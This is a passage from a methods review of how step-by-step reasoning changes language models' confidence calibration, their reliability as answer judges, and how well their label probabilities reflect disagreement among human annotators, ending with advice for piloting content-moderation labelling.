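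The researchers measured confidence in three ways. The first was the probability of the answer's tokens. The second was a self-report, for which they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was confident, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The third was agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one. The table shows their results averaged over the 16 model-dataset pairs.

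| Confidence measure | Average ECE, direct prompt | Average ECE, chain-of-thought prompt | Pairs in which reasoning improved ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | 0.25 | 0.32 | 3 of 16 |
| Self-report | 0.34 | 0.33 | 10 of 16 |
| Agreement | 0.34 | 0.24 | 16 of 16 |

Lower accuracy does not fully explain why reasoning makes answer-token confidence less calibrated. For InternVL3-9B on visual mathematics, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.047 to 0.200 while accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

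Reasoning also changed which measure had the lowest ECE. It was usually answer tokens under the direct prompt and agreement after reasoning. Their average ECEs in those settings were close, at 0.25 and 0.24, but agreement required ten reasoning traces per question instead of a single short answer.

With reasoning, self-reports became better calibrated in all eight pairs involving exam questions or mathematics, but worse in six of the eight involving pets or everyday knowledge. Reasoning also lowered every model's accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions, which probably explains part of the worse calibration.

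Welch and colleagues focused mainly on whether confidence could identify wrong answers. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly errors disappear as the least confident answers are removed. It is 0 if the answers are removed in random order and 1 if the order is perfect. On this measure, too, answer-token confidence got worse with reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics, the ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 with a chain-of-thought prompt, and to 0.01 in a reasoning-trained version of the same model. The ratio for agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.68 with the prompt and to 0.77 in the reasoning-trained version.

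The pet photographs are an exception to the researchers' claim that agreement is robust under reasoning. On that task, agreement became better calibrated in all four models but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the ratio fell from 0.53 to 0.26. Naming a breed from a photograph is probably the closest of the four tasks to labelling a short comment, since there is little to work out step by step.

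### Why confidence after a trace follows the trace

When a reasoning trace ends in a verdict, the probability the model then gives a label mostly reflects that verdict, which affects calibration. Suppose a model writes a trace for each of 100 comments, gives the label named in each trace a probability of 0.96, and labels 70 of the comments correctly. The 0.96 may accurately predict the model's own next word, but it overstates the chance that the label is right by 26 percentage points.

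Welch and colleagues call this "implicit answer conditioning". In one of their examples, a model answered a measurement question with 3 inches, both with and without reasoning, when the correct answer was 2. With reasoning, its confidence rose as the trace converged on 3 and ended higher than under the direct prompt. On visual mathematics, confidence in the answer token rose at nearly the same rate whether the trace ended in a right or wrong answer.

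They tested the explanation by editing reasoning traces. For 3,900 everyday-knowledge questions where Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning trace contained its final answer, they masked every mention of that answer in the trace and recalculated its probability. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens.

| Text before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
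| Original trace | 0.141 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Removing mentions of the answer from the reasoning trace restored most of the ranking performance lost to reasoning, even though the final answers, and therefore the accuracy, stayed the same. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between confidence and how often the trace mentioned the answer, because a model might simply repeat easy answers more. However, the experiment measured ranking, not ECE, and on visual mathematics even random masking badly damaged the ranking, perhaps because it destroyed steps of the calculation.

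Agreement avoids part of the problem because each sample has its own reasoning trace. But it only measures how often the model gives the same answer, so if all ten traces make the same mistake, agreement is 100% even though the answer is wrong.

A jump in confidence during reasoning can also be justified. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence after reasoning as an estimate of whether this particular answer is correct. If a model solves half of the equations of a certain kind, a confidence of 0.5 is right before it starts. Afterwards, 0.95 could be right for a solution that checks out, and 0.05 for one that does not. A reasoning trace about the council comment rarely contains anything comparable to checking a solution, so the same jump is harder to justify.

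### Longer reasoning and overconfidence

Several studies have tested whether more reasoning makes models overstate their confidence when they express it in words or numbers. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which rate confidence in their findings as low, medium, high or very high. The models had to guess these ratings, which were hidden from them. They also had to guess the cancer-hazard categories that an international agency has assigned to 1,053 substances and exposures.

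One experiment varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On the climate statements, the model's average confidence was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer hazards, overconfidence grew from 15.6% without thinking to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, a gain of ten statements, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum.

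The researchers used "calibration" in an unusual sense, numbering the climate categories from 0 to 3 and comparing the model's average with the experts' average. A model that swapped equal numbers of "low" and "very high" labels would therefore show no overconfidence. The model was also guessing how confident experts were, not how likely its own guess was to be correct.

The same study gives little evidence that reasoning-trained models are more overconfident than others. The reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the climate statements 0.07 of a category too high on average, compared with 0.28 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, neither of which is a reasoning model. The evidence that larger reasoning budgets do harm therefore comes from a single model, although the effect appeared on both sets of statements.

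Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. They write in their abstract that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but the models' expected calibration error (ECE) improved on average. On graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered the ECE by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose by more.

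They found the clearest overconfidence on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, where the ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so the ECE equals the average confidence. The selection also leaves out every question that extra reasoning corrected. The result shows that models tend to be more confident in persistent mistakes after more reasoning, which matters to anyone relying on that confidence to catch mistakes, but it doesn't show that confidence became less reliable overall.

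The data in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) point against the general effect that its title suggests. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions using four prompts, ranging from a direct prompt to one that asked for several approaches and a check of the work.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
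| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECE values cannot be right. Under the researchers' formula, ECE must be at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so it should be at least 0.49 without reasoning. The claim that light reasoning is worst for calibration depends on these values. The difference between average confidence and accuracy halved from no reasoning to heavy reasoning, because accuracy rose by 28 percentage points while average confidence rose only from about 0.95 to 0.98.

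Even that improvement is uncertain, because only 42% of responses across the whole study, which included a larger model, contained a usable answer and confidence value. Hiremath and Hiremath point out that hedged answers were more likely to be excluded, which would make the model look more confident than it was.

### When reasoning improves stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on the other side. It compares six reasoning-trained models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The models answered two sets of factual questions and four sets of harder multiple-choice questions, and chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

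They report that the reasoning-trained model was better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the factual set TriviaQA, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.042, while the chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had 0.129. Their accuracy was nearly equal (72.7% and 71.8%). The chat model placed more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands.

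The count is slightly too generous, because the full results contain a fourth exception, a set of mathematics questions on which R1-Distill-Qwen had the higher ECE, 0.105 against 0.094. The main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on all six datasets, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem overturns the general result. In a separate test that used only verbal confidence levels, the Qwen3 figures are not duplicates, and its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.079 with thinking and 0.169 without.

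The researchers told both chat models and reasoning-trained models to reason step by step, so the study doesn't compare reasoning with direct answers. Long, exploratory traces went with better-calibrated stated confidence than short, conventional ones. When the researchers interrupted the traces on one factual dataset, the chat models were best calibrated before any reasoning and worse by the end, while the reasoning-trained models' calibration improved steadily.

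To find out which parts of the reasoning improved calibration, Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces, then prompted the original model again for its answer and confidence.

| Trace | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the final assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
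| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Cutting a trace down to the argument for its final answer removed nearly all the benefit, although accuracy barely changed. Removing the hedging phrases worsened the ECE, but it improved the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.782 to 0.837 because the model then used almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 65%, and the answers at 95% were mostly right.

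Another experiment kept each model the same and added three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's exploratory reasoning to the prompt. This lowered the ECE of all three chat models tested, with little change in accuracy. GLM-4-32B's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. However, making a model reason longer by adding "Wait" to the end of a finished trace did not consistently improve calibration.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models with models trained on other models' reasoning traces and models trained by reinforcement learning, all given a chain-of-thought prompt. It found that calibration improved on problems that require reasoning, but not always on factual questions. The table gives the ECE of the models' stated confidence.

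| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 0.752 | 0.411 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (trained on traces) | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
| Skywork-32B (further reinforcement learning) | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.624 | 0.442 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 0.570 | 0.354 | 0.515 | 0.356 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.299 |

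On competition mathematics, much of the gain comes from accuracy, which rose from 10% for Qwen2.5-32B to 66% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But the AUROC also rose, from 0.695 to 0.813, so confidence became better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

On the two factual sets, SimpleQA and FreshQA, refusals complicate the comparison because the ECE covers only attempted questions. The 32-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer 2,492 questions, while the two reasoning models of that size declined fewer than 80 each. On the questions that all three attempted, the reasoning models were still slightly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.640 after training on traces and 0.600 after further reinforcement learning, compared with 0.591 for the chat model.

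Zeng and colleagues also found that longer traces on science questions went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. ECE showed no clear trend up to 10,000 tokens and rose modestly beyond that for the smaller models. These results are compatible with the growth in overconfidence that Lacombe and colleagues found. At a fixed setting, a model writes longer traces for harder questions and is less confident because the questions are harder, whereas a larger thinking budget changes its reasoning on all questions.

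### What explains the conflicting results

The sharpest conflict in the results is explained by how confidence was measured. In the same models on the same questions, reasoning usually made answer-token probabilities a worse measure of confidence and agreement between samples a better one. Stated confidence fell in between. The two experiments that edited reasoning traces suggest why. Masking the conclusion made token probabilities informative again, while removing doubts and alternatives made stated confidence worse. When a trace weighs other answers, the model can draw on them to state lower confidence, but the label that follows "so the answer is" remains easy to predict. Weighing alternatives doesn't always lead to moderate ratings, since the models that Kamath and colleagues tested usually listed alternatives but still rarely gave medium likelihoods.

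How reasoning affects the calibration of stated confidence depends on the task. The vision-language models, the two models with adjustable effort and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models all tended to become better calibrated on mathematics or science, but became worse calibrated on at least some questions that depend on recalling facts. Reasoning can correct a calculation, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned or reveal whether most annotators found a comment harmful. Ordinary labelling may therefore resemble the factual questions more than the mathematics, although none of these studies tested that.

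Differences between models are harder to explain. DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on factual questions, but the smaller reasoning models were no better calibrated than their chat counterparts. Size, training method or accuracy could be responsible. Mei and colleagues also gave each model's reasoning trace to a second copy of the model and asked that copy to look for flaws before stating its confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, and the researchers could not say why.

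Yoon and colleagues found R1-Distill-Qwen-32B better calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on both of their factual datasets, but Zeng and colleagues found it worse calibrated on both of theirs. Question difficulty may partly explain the disagreement, since the models answered about 72% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA questions.

The format of the confidence question may also explain part of the conflict between the two teams' results. Yoon's team had R1-Distill-Qwen write an assessment of its confidence and choose from ten bands, each with a description, while Zeng's team asked for a percentage. When Yoon's team asked for a plain probability instead, R1-Distill-Qwen's advantage nearly disappeared on TriviaQA (0.184 against 0.195) and reversed slightly on NonambigQA (0.380 against 0.374), though its AUROC was still clearly higher on both. Neither team used the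 other's test questions, so we don't know how much of the conflict comes from the format rather than the questions.

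## Choosing a prompt and a way to read the answer

Before comparing a direct prompt with a reasoning prompt, a researcher has to check that the direct prompt produces direct answers, because often it does not. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline. In 16, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning.

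### Requested and forced direct answers

A requested direct answer is what the model writes when the prompt asks for only the answer. To get a forced direct answer, the researcher writes the opening of the reply and cuts the model off a few words later. Ariel and colleagues tried both on 29 open-weight models, six larger ones and the commercial model Qwen4-Max. They turned off reasoning mode in every model that allowed it. For forced answers, they let the model write up to 16 tokens after the opening.

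When the 29 models were asked for a final answer without any working, 43% of their replies to mathematics problems ran past 16 tokens. So did 32% of their replies on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks whose answers are mostly a letter, a word or two, or a number. Some of these long replies only restated the question, but about two-thirds of the long mathematics replies and 44% of the long BIG-Bench Hard replies contained a step of reasoning. So about one in seven of all BIG-Bench Hard replies included reasoning that the prompt had told the model to leave out.

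Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model on the mathematics sets, gave long replies to 79% of the competition problems when an answer was requested. A chain-of-thought prompt raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over requested answers and by 16.0 over forced ones. The 2.7-point gain is close to what one would expect if long replies were as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short replies were as accurate as forced ones. The prompt would then help only on the 21% of problems that got short replies, for an expected gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points.

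The same dilution would affect measurements of concentration. Suppose a model gives its top label an average probability of 0.60 when forced to answer at once and 0.95 after a trace, a rise of 0.35. If 40% of its requested "direct" answers contain a trace, the requested average is 0.74 and the apparent rise is 0.21. For a second model with the same forced and after-trace averages that reasons in 80% of its requested "direct" answers, the apparent rise would be 0.07. A researcher could conclude that reasoning hardly affects the second model, when it affects both equally. In the accuracy data, switching between the forced and requested baselines changed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models.

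Studies that force an answer by reading the label tokens straight after a fixed opening, such as "Label:", avoid most of this problem. It is more likely to affect studies that let the model finish its reply and then look for a label. It probably affects labelling less than mathematics. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models told not to think wrote more visible reasoning on multiple-choice tasks than on yes-or-no tasks, and the most on open-ended ones.

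Forcing an answer can cause the opposite error. A model might not be able to use what it has learned when it has to answer at once, as may have happened with the distilled model that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested. If this happens, a comparison with its forced answers would exaggerate how much reasoning concentrates its judgement. It is safer to measure both baselines and report how often the requested answers were long.

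Instructions alone do not reliably keep replies short. When told not to show any working "under any circumstances", the 29 models still gave long replies to a third of the grade-school mathematics problems. Showing five example problems with only their answers cut long replies from 44% to 4%, although examples can also change which answer a model gives. Models that only score a fixed list of options in a single pass avoid the problem because they write no text.

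### When reasoning makes a better judge

Reasoning clearly helps on judgements that have a right answer to work out. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had three small Qwen 3 models pick the better of two chatbot answers from RewardBench, with and without thinking. Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at every model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking used 1.8 times as much computation, while putting seven worked examples in the prompt took eight times as much and added 4.5 points.

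| Type of question, 4B model | Accuracy, no thinking | Accuracy, thinking | Same verdict in both orders, no thinking | Same verdict in both orders, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 76.4% | 96.4% |

Thinking helps mostly on difficult comparisons and on mathematics and code. The safety questions, which test whether a reply follows a policy, are the closest to content moderation. On these, a written rubric without thinking scored 95.3%, against 87.7% for thinking without a rubric. A moderation team might therefore gain more from a clearer guideline than from step-by-step reasoning.

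These results fit Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that small judges needed an explanation to choose between two answers, even though explanations usually made them worse at scoring answers one at a time. RewardBench labels one answer in every pair as better, so these results do not show that thinking brings a judge closer to the range of opinions among people who disagree.

More reasoning can also make verdicts more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often a judge contradicted itself when they swapped the order of the two answers. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high reduced these contradictions, though the researchers call the gain minor. Contradictions fell by 16.1% when the judge wrote its criteria once per question and then applied them to every pair of answers.

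People contradicted each other on 33% of the hard pairs in the same study, compared with 25% for the best model. Feng and colleagues take this as a warning about human labels. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the 33% includes ordinary differences of opinion. A judge can also be perfectly consistent by always agreeing with the same 60% of people.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that reasoning can raise average accuracy while making individual answers less dependable. They asked eight models graduate-level science questions 25 times each. A chain-of-thought prompt raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But most of the models without built-in reasoning answered fewer questions correctly all 25 times, with a drop of 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.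 Models with built-in reasoning gained about 3% at best and took 20–80% longer. The study requested direct answers but did not force them, so it may understate the gains for any model that reasoned anyway.

The most recent comparison found almost no effect of reasoning effort on accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to very hard academic questions as correct or incorrect, given the official answer. Accuracy at low and medium effort differed by 0.1 percentage points on average. On the 47 items where fewer than 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, accuracy differed by 0.3 points between the two effort levels, although 13.5% of verdicts changed. These changes were not statistically significant and may be ordinary variation between runs. Using a different model changed 36.5% of verdicts on the same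 items.

This is a good reason not to use medium effort when grading answers against a key, but it is weaker evidence about contested labels. Low effort is not the same as no reasoning, and the disagreement on the 47 items was among the judges, not among people. For most other items, the "correct" verdict was the judges' majority verdict, which limits how much accuracy could differ. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also collected human ratings of toxicity and sentiment but did not vary effort on those tasks.

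### Recovering the spread

Averaging over several traces captures the variation between them, but each trace adds computation. In the earlier example, 60% of traces supported "harmful" and each put 0.96 on the label it supported. With 20 traces, averaging the token probabilities estimates the probability of "harmful" with a standard error of 0.103. Counting labels is only slightly less precise, at 0.110, because each trace already puts nearly all its probability on one label. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 85 traces. A researcher who only needs the average over 500 comments needs far fewer traces per comment, since the errors largely cancel.

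Taking the mean score instead of the most likely one recovers degrees of preference from a single distribution. This needs no extra model calls when token probabilities are available, but the labels must have a numerical order. When Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with average human verdicts on MT-Bench, using the mean cut the squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 when the model gave no explanation. Rounding the means to whole numbers raised the error to 0.146. The mean doesn't show how the probability is spread, so a model split evenly between "not harmful" and "harmful" gets the same mean as one certain of "borderline".

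Asking a model to predict the distribution of annotators' labels recovers information about other people's judgments that its own label may hide. The prompt should name the group of annotators, include their guideline, list the labels and ask for percentages that add up to 100. If it asks for reasoning, it should ask how different readers might interpret the text. This adds only a few words of output, but the forecast needs checking against real annotators' labels. Averaging several forecasts gives a more stable result.

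A more elaborate method uses the arguments in a trace but ignores its verdict. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind the trace-swapping study, starts with a trace from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. A second model lists every statement in the trace that supports or opposes an option. Two programs that split text into clauses then help match each statement to the original wording, which removes invented or garbled arguments. A small judge model reads the question with the extracted statements and ranks the options or gives each a probability.

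The test used 500 inference items with 100 human judgements each. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical.

| What the judge read | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Total variation distance from human split |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.497 | 0.278 |
| Supporting arguments from R1's trace | 0.605 | 0.260 |
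| Supporting arguments from QwQ's trace | 0.610 | 0.255 |
| Explanations written by people | 0.741 | 0.245 |

The ranking of the labels moved clearly closer to the human ranking, but the distribution barely moved. Even human-written explanations brought the distribution only slightly closer, so the small judge may be limiting the improvement. Arguments against options usually made results worse, perhaps because the rejections in the traces are worded vaguely.

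Chen and colleagues argue for judging models by rankings because rankings change less than percentages do when the annotators change. Across four datasets that share 15 items, 43.3% of comparisons gave the same ranking and only 2.2% gave identical percentages. Identical percentages are hard to get in this test because one dataset has four annotators per item and another has five, so shares from those two can match exactly only at 0 or 1. Rankings also don't show the size of a disagreement. A 55–35–10 split and a 97–2–1 split have the same ranking, but a moderator would want to treat them differently.

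Fitting a temperature to soft labels corrects concentration that is similar on every item. The researcher takes the probabilities $p_k$ that the model gives on a small annotated set, computes

$$q_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

and chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest average cross-entropy with the annotators' shares. With only one number to fit, a small set will do. But the correction can't tell clear items from contested ones if the trace made the model equally certain of both. Take a model that gives 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 on two comments, one that annotators split 55–35–10 and one that they split 97–2–1.

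| Temperature | Model's probabilities | Cross-entropy, 55–35–10 | Cross-entropy, 97–2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 1.71 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.57, 0.24, 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

A temperature of about 4 works best for the contested comment but makes the prediction for the clear one much worse. Fitting one temperature to both comments gives about 2.1, which assigns 0.77 to the top label on each. If the model's confidence varies with human disagreement, even within a narrow range such as 0.90 to 0.99, a temperature can widen that range enough to be useful. Averaging traces first makes such variation more likely.

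Training for numerical scores is the most expensive remedy. In ordinary training, a model that should answer 1 but puts probability 0.3 on another score gets the same penalty whether that score is 2 or 5. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, add a penalty on the mean score. For a prompt $x$, a trace $s$ and a correct score $y^*$, the training loss is

$$\lambda\Big(\sum_{y=1}^{5} y\,p(y \mid x, s) - y^*\Big)^2 - \log p(s, y^* \mid x)$$

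where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new penalty. With the remaining 0.7 on the correct score of 1, putting 0.3 on 2 gives a squared error of 0.09, and putting it on 5 gives 1.44. The second term teaches the model to write the trace and the score. Training runs in two stages. The model first learns from GPT-4's traces, then writes its own for the same examples, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on those.

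On four sets of chatbot answers, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an average correlation of 0.650 with the reference scores, compared with 0.557 after ordinary training with reasoning. Squared-error training without reasoning reached 0.623, so most of the improvement came from treating scores as numbers. Without the second stage, the correlation was 0.556. Averaging up to five traces improved the ordinarily trained model but made little difference to the new one. The new model did better with one trace than the ordinarily trained model did with several.

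The method needs access to output probabilities and used about 100,000 training examples. GPT-4 assigned the scores in those examples, so the model learned to predict one grader's scores. If the scores came from many people, the squared-error term would pull the model's mean score towards theirs, but it would not by itself teach the model how much their ratings vary.

Averaging over different models is cheaper and works even when reasoning leads each model to put nearly all its probability on one answer. In the ratings that Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected, combining three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. For pairwise verdicts, Feng and colleagues found that panels of models were up to 15% more consistent than their best member, while letting copies of one model debate usually made verdicts less consistent.

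### Keeping probabilities for later regression

Researchers often label texts to answer another question, such as whether partisan outlets publish more opinion than centrist ones. Wang and Li tested whether a model's probabilities for all the labels work better for this than its top label alone. They used the same three models as before, again without reasoning, on news sentences, hate speech and protest reports.

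When the model's output simply replaced the human labels, probabilities gave lower error in only five of nine comparisons. When the researchers also used a few hundred human labels to correct the model, probabilities won all nine. The correction replaces each text's label with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the model's value for a category, $Y_i$ is 1 if people chose that category and 0 otherwise, $S_i$ is 1 if the text is in the human-labelled sample, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of being in the sample. On average over possible samples, the model's errors cancel and $\tilde{Y}_i$ equals the human label. A better $g_i$ makes the result less noisy, because the gap $Y_i - g_i$ is smaller.

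For example, suppose people consider 60% of a group of comments harmful. If the model gives "harmful" 0.60 on each comment, the average squared gap is 0.24. If the researcher keeps only the top label, $g_i$ is 1 and the average squared gap is 0.40. A model that reasons first and gives 0.97 would have an average of 0.38, only slightly better than the hard label. Wang and Li did not test reasoning, but this suggests that using one confident trace per text would lose most of the advantage of keeping the probabilities.

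The size of the advantage depended on the correction. When the model's output was used directly as $g_i$, probabilities gave 3% to 21% lower error than hard labels, but on hate speech two of the three models did worse than human labels alone. Fitting a small regression to predict human labels from the model's output beat human labels alone in all nine comparisons. With the regression, probabilities gave only 0.6% to 4% lower error than hard labels, which at small labeling budgets reduced the number of human labels needed on news and protests by about 6% to 12%.

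On hate speech, the saving at 150 labelled comments ranged from 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to about zero for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose probabilities were highly concentrated. Converting Luna's probabilities to log-ratios, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1, improved its results.

### Matching the method to the purpose

| Purpose | Prompt to try first | Read-out | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one correct answer | Reasoning, with a clear rubric | Most common answer over several runs | Accuracy or F1 |
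| Describe how people disagree about a text | Ask for a named group's split, with reasoning about different readings | Average of several stated distributions | Distance from the soft label |
| Rank texts or answers by scoring each one | Direct prompt | Mean score, unrounded | Agreement with human ranking |
| Choose between two answers | Reasoning, with both orders | Average over the two orders | Accuracy on pairs |
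| Estimate a share or trend in a large collection | Ask for label probabilities, without reasoning | Full probabilities, corrected with human labels | Error of the final estimate |

These are starting points, because most of the evidence comes from a few models and tasks. For the last purpose, the human-labelled texts must be a random sample with known chances of selection. Labelling only the texts that were difficult for the model would bias the estimate unless the researcher accounts for that choice.

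### A pilot test

A pilot on the researcher's own texts will usually be more informative than any published comparison. For the council story, 200 randomly chosen comments with ten annotators each would be enough to detect fairly large differences. The researcher would then run the same model on each comment in six ways.

| Prompt | Read-out | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forced direct answer | Label-token probabilities | Judgement with no written reasoning |
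| Requested direct answer | Label in the reply, and reply length | What the ordinary direct prompt delivers |
| Chain-of-thought, one trace | Label-token probabilities | Concentration after a trace |
| Chain-of-thought, ten traces | Average of the ten distributions | Spread between traces |
| Annotators' split, direct | Stated distribution | Knowledge of people's answers |
| Annotators' split, with reasoning | Average of several stated distributions | Whether reasoning improves the forecast |

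Researchers who can't see token probabilities can use repeated sampling instead for the methods in the first four rows. If they also can't write the start of the model's reply, they can't use the method in the first row. Each prompt should have at least two wordings, since Ariel and colleagues found that in 13% of model pairs, rewording the request for a direct answer changed which model gained more. In their mathematics tests, 50 questions were enough to estimate how often a model gave long replies.

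Accuracy or F1 shows how well each set-up finds the majority label. For closeness to the annotators, the soft Brier score is a good choice when there are few of them. The difference between two predictions $q$ and $r$ on one comment is

$$\sum_k (q_k - h_k)^2 - \sum_k (r_k - h_k)^2 = \sum_k (q_k^2 - r_k^2) - 2\sum_k h_k\,(q_k - r_k)$$

The annotators' shares $h_k$ appear here only in a weighted sum, so random errors in them add noise but do not favour either prediction on average. With the Manhattan distance, such errors can favour one prediction on average.

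The researcher should also compare the entropy of each set-up with that of the annotators, and count the lowest and highest labels separately. With three labels and ten annotators, the entropy of the votes on a contested comment is about 0.14 bits too low on average, so a model that looks slightly too uncertain may be about right. When reporting results on contested comments, it is best to pick the comments using five annotators' votes and score against the other five. Otherwise, some comments will count as contested only because of a chance split in the same votes used for scoring.

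The researcher should compare two set-ups by their average difference over the same comments, using the score that fits the purpose. If the per-comment differences in soft Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 200 comments has a standard error of 0.014, so a difference below about 0.03 could easily be chance. The researcher should set the smallest difference worth paying for before looking at the results, then choose the cheapest set-up that is within that margin of the best. If the pilot can't rule out a difference larger than the margin, the researcher should add more comments.

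The results also show which remedy to try. If the label distribution from one trace is much narrower than the annotators' split but the average over ten traces is not, averaging is worth the extra computation. If the ten traces nearly always agree and the distribution from the forced direct answer is just as narrow, removing the reasoning will not help, and it is better to ask the model for a distribution or fit a temperature. Researchers should fit any temperature on half of the comments and test it on the other half. If the direct answers are broad but the traces all favour one label, researchers should read some of the traces, because the reasoning may rely on something in the guideline that the annotators missed.

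Every set-up should also beat a baseline that ignores the text. One such baseline takes the average split of human labels across half of the comments and predicts that split for every comment in the other half. If no set-up beats it, there is no evidence that the model can identify which comments divide people, and the budget is better spent on more annotators.
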